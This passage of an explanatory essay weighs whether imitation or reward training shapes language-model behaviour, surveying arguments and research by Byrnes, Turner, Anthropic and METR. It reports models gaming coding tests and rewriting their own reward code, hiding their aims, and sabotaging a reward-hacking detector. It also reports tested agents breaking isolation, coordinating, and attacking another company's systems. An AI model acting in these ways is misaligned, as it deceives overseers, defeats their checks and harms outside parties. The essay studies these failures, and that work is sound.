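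He also argues that the danger will grow whichever way AI develops. If language models keep relying mainly on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI will overtake them. If developers do get language models that far, he thinks it will be by adding consequentialism. To illustrate this, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years. To build a new civilisation, they would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a test of consequences could keep errors from piling up.

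One reader replied that people pursue consequences but are restrained by their social instincts, and that a good enough imitator would copy both, so it could invent things without being ruthless. Byrnes answers that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to a subject absent from its training data. His either/or therefore depends on a prediction about what imitation can't learn, which he supports with an argument but no experiment.

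### The case that imitation is safe

Christiano thought that a working copycat would do nothing its user wouldn't do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to the risk of human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would allow everyone to die. An advanced imitation learner should imitate humans well, and an AI system that gained total control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation.

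Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter consider involve a hidden planner inside the imitator. To predict people who plan, a network may need to plan, and a planner might select taking over the world as the surest way to reach its goal. They reply that a planning routine only returns a list of actions. If the imitator is predicting how an engineer would build a computer, the routine may work out which emails to send and what to buy, but the imitator uses this plan to predict the engineer's next word, without sending or buying anything. It also only needs to simulate human planning, which is a bit lazy and far from optimal.

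In a more worrying version, the hidden planner deliberately imitates well during training so that it survives until release, when it can act on its own goals. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. The planner would need to believe that the world continues after the next parameter update, although that belief has never helped it to predict text. Its only contribution throughout training would also be to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating, which they consider trivial. Gradient descent should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

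Another objection is that "do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so a model trained to imitate people might learn the simpler rule instead. One reply is that the rule has to fit all the data, and people never act as thoroughly as someone who would take over the world just to be sure of finishing a task. Even careful human work is therefore easy to distinguish from optimal planning.

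The argument is only about extinction, which is narrower than its title might suggest. A faithful imitator of people could still lie, threaten or commit fraud. Rare behaviour also adds up over many uses. If one writer in 10,000 would sabotage a piece of work, a perfect imitator handling a million such pieces would sabotage about 100. We also can't infer what millions of fast copies could do together from the fact that no individual has ever controlled the world.

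The argument also doesn't carry over to a model trained first by imitation and then optimised for reward. Cohen and other colleagues argued in their work on KL penalties that a reward optimiser can seek out the few inhuman actions to which an imperfect imitator gives too much probability, even though the imitator on its own would rarely take them.

### Predicting what people could not have predicted

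In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list of products followed by their prime factors. Someone can write "10,403 = 101 × 103" by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting what follows "10,403 =" has to find the factors. Its loss on the first factor is log 143, or about 5.0, if it guesses evenly among the 143 three-digit primes, and close to zero if it can factorise the number. Gradient descent therefore favours parameters that enable the model to factorise.

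Other kinds of text are similarly hard to predict. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model must predict the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers themselves may not have been able to foresee. An essay may have taken days to revise, but the model must predict each word in a single pass through its layers. Mistakes are also harder to predict than to make, because the model has to work out which mistake a particular writer is about to make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, he would be surprised if the resulting model thought as people do.

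The examples show that the next-token loss can keep rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but not how far any real network will improve. Readers of the essay raised two other objections. One is that practically every task is harder than being human in this sense, including calculating the digits of π, so the comparison tells us little about language models. The other is that the title is about what the models are, while the argument is only about the task they train on. As Astral Codex Ten argues about the phrase "next-token predictor", a training task doesn't determine the computations that training produces.

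The argument matters most for behaviour when developers combine the objectives. A model that was superhuman at prediction would still write like a person if developers only sampled from its predictions. But if they then optimised it for reward, it could use some of what it had learned in order to predict people, such as how to tell which lie a particular reader would believe.

### One model, many characters

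The pseudonymous researcher janus describes a base model as a simulator, and the people and AI systems that appear in its text as the things it simulates. On this account, neither "imitator" nor "agent" describes the model well. It continues the speeches of a hero and a villain in the same scene without favouring either, just as the laws of physics apply equally to saints, murderers and rocks. A character may pursue a goal skilfully for several pages and vanish when the scene changes. During pretraining the model never influences the text it has to continue, so the loss gives it no direct incentive to steer events towards a particular ending.

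A base model's conduct depends on the prompt, so it has no single character that anyone could measure as good or bad. Improving its predictions doesn't make the characters it simulates better people, and may even make the villains more competent. Imitation produces human-like conduct in the sense that the model can simulate a wide range of characters. To get a reliably decent one, developers have to select it by prompting, SFT or RLHF.

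*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that developers could use a powerful predictor safely by giving it contexts in which the most likely continuation is a desirable one. It also warns of potentially fatal problems, particularly when the model predicts the output of other AI systems. Pretraining corpora now contain a lot of AI output, along with decades of fiction about machines that turn on their makers. A model that takes its context to be the work of an advanced AI will predict what that AI would write. The fact that no human has taken over the world is then less reassuring, because the model is no longer predicting a human.

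Cohen and Hutter argue that a human who writes fiction about a superintelligence can describe its victory but can't supply a plan that would work in reality, so a model that imitates the author can't either. This argument is weaker for text written by a highly capable AI system. It is also weaker for lesser harms, since a person can write a workable plan for something like cheating on a test.

People also disagree over whether simulating a kind person amounts to being kind. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents both positions in a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir says that predicting a conversation in a bar doesn't make anyone drunk, so predicting nice people doesn't make a model nice. Simplicia replies that predicting the answers to arithmetic problems does mean doing the arithmetic, and that safety requires only nice behaviour, whatever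 produces it. Her reply seems sufficient while the model's outputs are samples from its predictions, but less so once reward selects among those outputs, because the reward may favour a different character.

### Does reward become the goal?

Byrnes's claim is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that a model trained on reward will have reward as its goal. Alex Turner disputed the stronger claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can't have both. He argues that reinforcement learning generally doesn't produce such agents.

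Turner bases his argument on how a policy gradient uses reward. The reward sets the size and direction of an update, and the model need not receive it as an input. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because "reward" suggests pleasure. In his example, a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led to that action, and these were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, since pressing it would make the robot care less about rubbish.

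Turner disputes the argument that training must produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects equally for everything that goes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things to the same extent. He too compares training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making it their aim. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the reward-maximising policy, but they assume that the learner tries every action often enough, which no real agent could do safely.

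Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. It doesn't cover programs like AlphaZero, which search for actions with the highest predicted score and so do choose moves for the sake of that score. He also noted in 2022 that he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, and he has since concluded that this matters. A robot trained from scratch would learn about rubbish long before it learned about reward, whereas a language model has read about reward, reward hacking and reward-seeking AI systems before its first reinforcement learning update. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, and an update can strengthen them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still expects that ordinary training won't produce it unprompted.

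Byrnes's prediction remains just as troubling in practice. If a coding model writes the expected test results into its program, the program is useless whether the model aims to pass tests, aims to finish quickly or has no aim at all. Turner distinguishes such shortcuts, often called specification gaming, from attempts to control the reward itself. Researchers usually call both "reward hacking", but only attempts to control the reward would be evidence against Turner's claim.

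Anthropic tested the difference in 2024 by training a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the last task, the model had access to the code that calculated its own reward, and it rewrote that code in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Its earlier training in gaming had therefore generalised a little, which is worrying, but it mostly left the code alone even when it could easily have changed it, as Turner would predict.

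### Cheating that spreads

A larger Anthropic study, published in November 2025, examined how learning to cheat affects the rest of a model's behaviour. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through additional training documents or through the prompt. One cheat was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass. They then applied reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew a model could exploit.

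The model learned to cheat on coding exercises, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour also worsened on unrelated tests. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about hiding its real aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It also cooperated with fictional malicious users. The training had not directly rewarded any of this behaviour.

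Standard RLHF on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat, but misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. The setup in Byrnes's diagram has the same weakness, because raters can only select against behaviour that appears in the answers they rate.

Changing one line of the prompt during reinforcement learning had a much larger effect. The new line described reward hacking as acceptable in this setting, or even welcome. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic calls this technique inoculation prompting and has used it in training Claude.

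The reward was the same with and without the new line, so reward alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation combines both objectives. In human writing, people who cheat where cheating is forbidden tend to be dishonest in other ways, while people who exploit a loophole with permission are following instructions. When a reward update strengthens forbidden cheating, it may also strengthen the broader dishonesty that the model learned to associate with such cheating in pretraining.

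A calculation based on janus's account shows how this could work. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to a malicious character and 99% to an honest one. Suppose also that the malicious character cheats half the time and the honest one 1% of the time. After one instance of cheating, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the malicious character to 34%. If the prompt permits cheating and both characters then cheat half the time, the probability stays at 1%. A network doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule during reinforcement learning, and the permission may also help by tying the cheating to a particular prompt. In either case, the spread depends on what the model learns to associate with cheating.

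Imitative training alone can produce the same pattern. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. The experiment used no reward, but like Anthropic's, it started with a pretrained model and trained it on conduct that looks malicious unless there is an innocent reason for it.

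These results weaken the simple claim that models learn to be nice from imitation and that reward removes this niceness. Imitation also supplied the associations through which cheating spread. But the result in the Anthropic study depended on rewarding cheating, and the researchers made the hacks easy to discover by telling the model about them and choosing tasks where they would work. The study therefore shows that training can have this result, but not how often ordinary training does.

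### Agents that pursue the score

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported cheating by OpenAI's o3, an already released model that had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. On a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%). On a larger and more varied set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). One possible reason for the difference is that the research tasks let the model see the code that calculated its score.

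When METR asked o3 whether such cheating matched what the user wanted, it said no ten out of ten times. The model could therefore tell what people would think of its solution, presumably from what it had learned from text, but this knowledge didn't determine what it did. Byrnes would expect this from a system that had learned about human wishes through imitation and how to get results through reward. Still, o3 cheated at a rate of 0.7% on the other tasks, so it was far from pursuing the score at every opportunity, even allowing for tasks on which cheating was difficult.

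A more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of the intended limits and attacked another company's systems. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by wanting to steal the answers.

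Of these cases, this one looks most like single-minded pursuit of a score. The agents went far beyond the task to find out how the scorer would judge them. Investigating the source of the score is also closer than faking a test result to the behaviour that Turner thought unlikely. But the information would be useful both to an agent trying to pass a test and to one pursuing reward for its own sake. Turner's definition requires a choice between completing the task unscored and getting the score without completing the task, and the agents didn't face that choice.

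It also isn't a controlled comparison. About 500 agents did not join, and an outside observer can't tell whether they declined or had no opportunity. Messages from other agents may have drawn in some that would not have acted alone, and following a group is common in human text. OpenAI could find out how much reinforcement learning contributed by running the same evaluation, safely contained, on earlier checkpoints of the model.

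### What the pure cases would look like

The table compares the main findings with what one would expect if a single objective explained everything.

| Finding | If imitation explained it | If reward optimisation explained it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 cheated far more on the tasks that showed it the scoring code | People in the same position would cheat about as often | Cheating should occur wherever the model finds a way to gain from it |
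| Learning to cheat on tests led to deceit elsewhere | Expected if human texts link the two | Expected only where deceit helps to protect or raise the score |
| Permission to cheat reduced the deceit | Expected, since permission changes what cheating implies about a character | Unexpected, since the rewards were unchanged |
| Cheating stayed above 99% with permission | Possible, since the prompt allowed it | Expected, since cheating still paid |

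Neither imitation nor reward optimisation explains every failure well. A model that sabotages a tool for detecting reward hacking could be trying to protect its future reward, for instance, but that doesn't explain why a model would help a malicious user. What the failures achieve looks like the result of optimisation, although they spread in a way that looks like imitation.

A purely imitative model should show human faults at roughly human rates. Its behaviour should change with the character in the prompt, and if it has access to the code that scores it, it should cheat no more often than people would. Byrnes gives Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023 as an example of this kind of failure. He believes it was trained with pretraining and SFT but no reinforcement learning. It threatened users and declared its love for one of them. He considers it badly misaligned, but in a recognisably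 human way, with little sign that it was planning to achieve anything.

This example is weak evidence, because Microsoft never published the full training recipe. Newer models are even harder to use as pure cases of imitation, because their training text includes the output of chatbots already trained on reward.

The behaviour of a model trained purely on reward should closely follow changes in the reward and ignore wording that doesn't affect it. The model should stop cheating once the check reliably catches it, and start again wherever it has learned that no check applies. Learning to cheat in one setting should not make it spiteful in another, because it would not have learned from people to associate cheating with bad character. Game-playing programs come close to this description, but no language model does, because every language model trained on reward first learned to imitate text.
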